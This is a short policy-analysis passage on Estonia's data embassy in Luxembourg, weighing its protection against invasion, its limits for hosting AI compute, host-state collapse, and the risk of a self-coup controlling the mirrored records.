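Data embassies protect records well against an invader or a faction that seizes the capital and wants to erase or alter them. If soldiers took the land register in Tallinn, a true copy would still exist in Luxembourg. Data embassies are much less useful for AI compute. A register needs little space and power, but a cluster that could run a country's public services on AI might need more electricity than a small host country could spare. A modest cluster running a single model for emergency planning would be more realistic,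 though no data embassy is known to have one.

The agreement also does not cover the collapse of the host state. Luxembourg's promise not to enter would still legally bind a new Luxembourg government, but mutinous troops would be unlikely to obey it. Estonia accepts this risk because Luxembourg is one of the most stable states. A government that rented space in the Gulf for its cheap electricity would be taking a greater risk.

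A self-coup is harder to insure against. The Estonian state controls the data embassy, in practice through officials in Tallinn with the right credentials. If a prime minister seized power unlawfully and those officials obeyed him, he would control the copies in Luxembourg as well as the originals. Luxembourg could refuse to cooperate, but it would first have to decide, possibly overnight, who spoke for Estonia. Estonia could prepare for this by giving a court or a parliamentary committee its own credentials for the site, so that no prime minister could wipe the copies alone.
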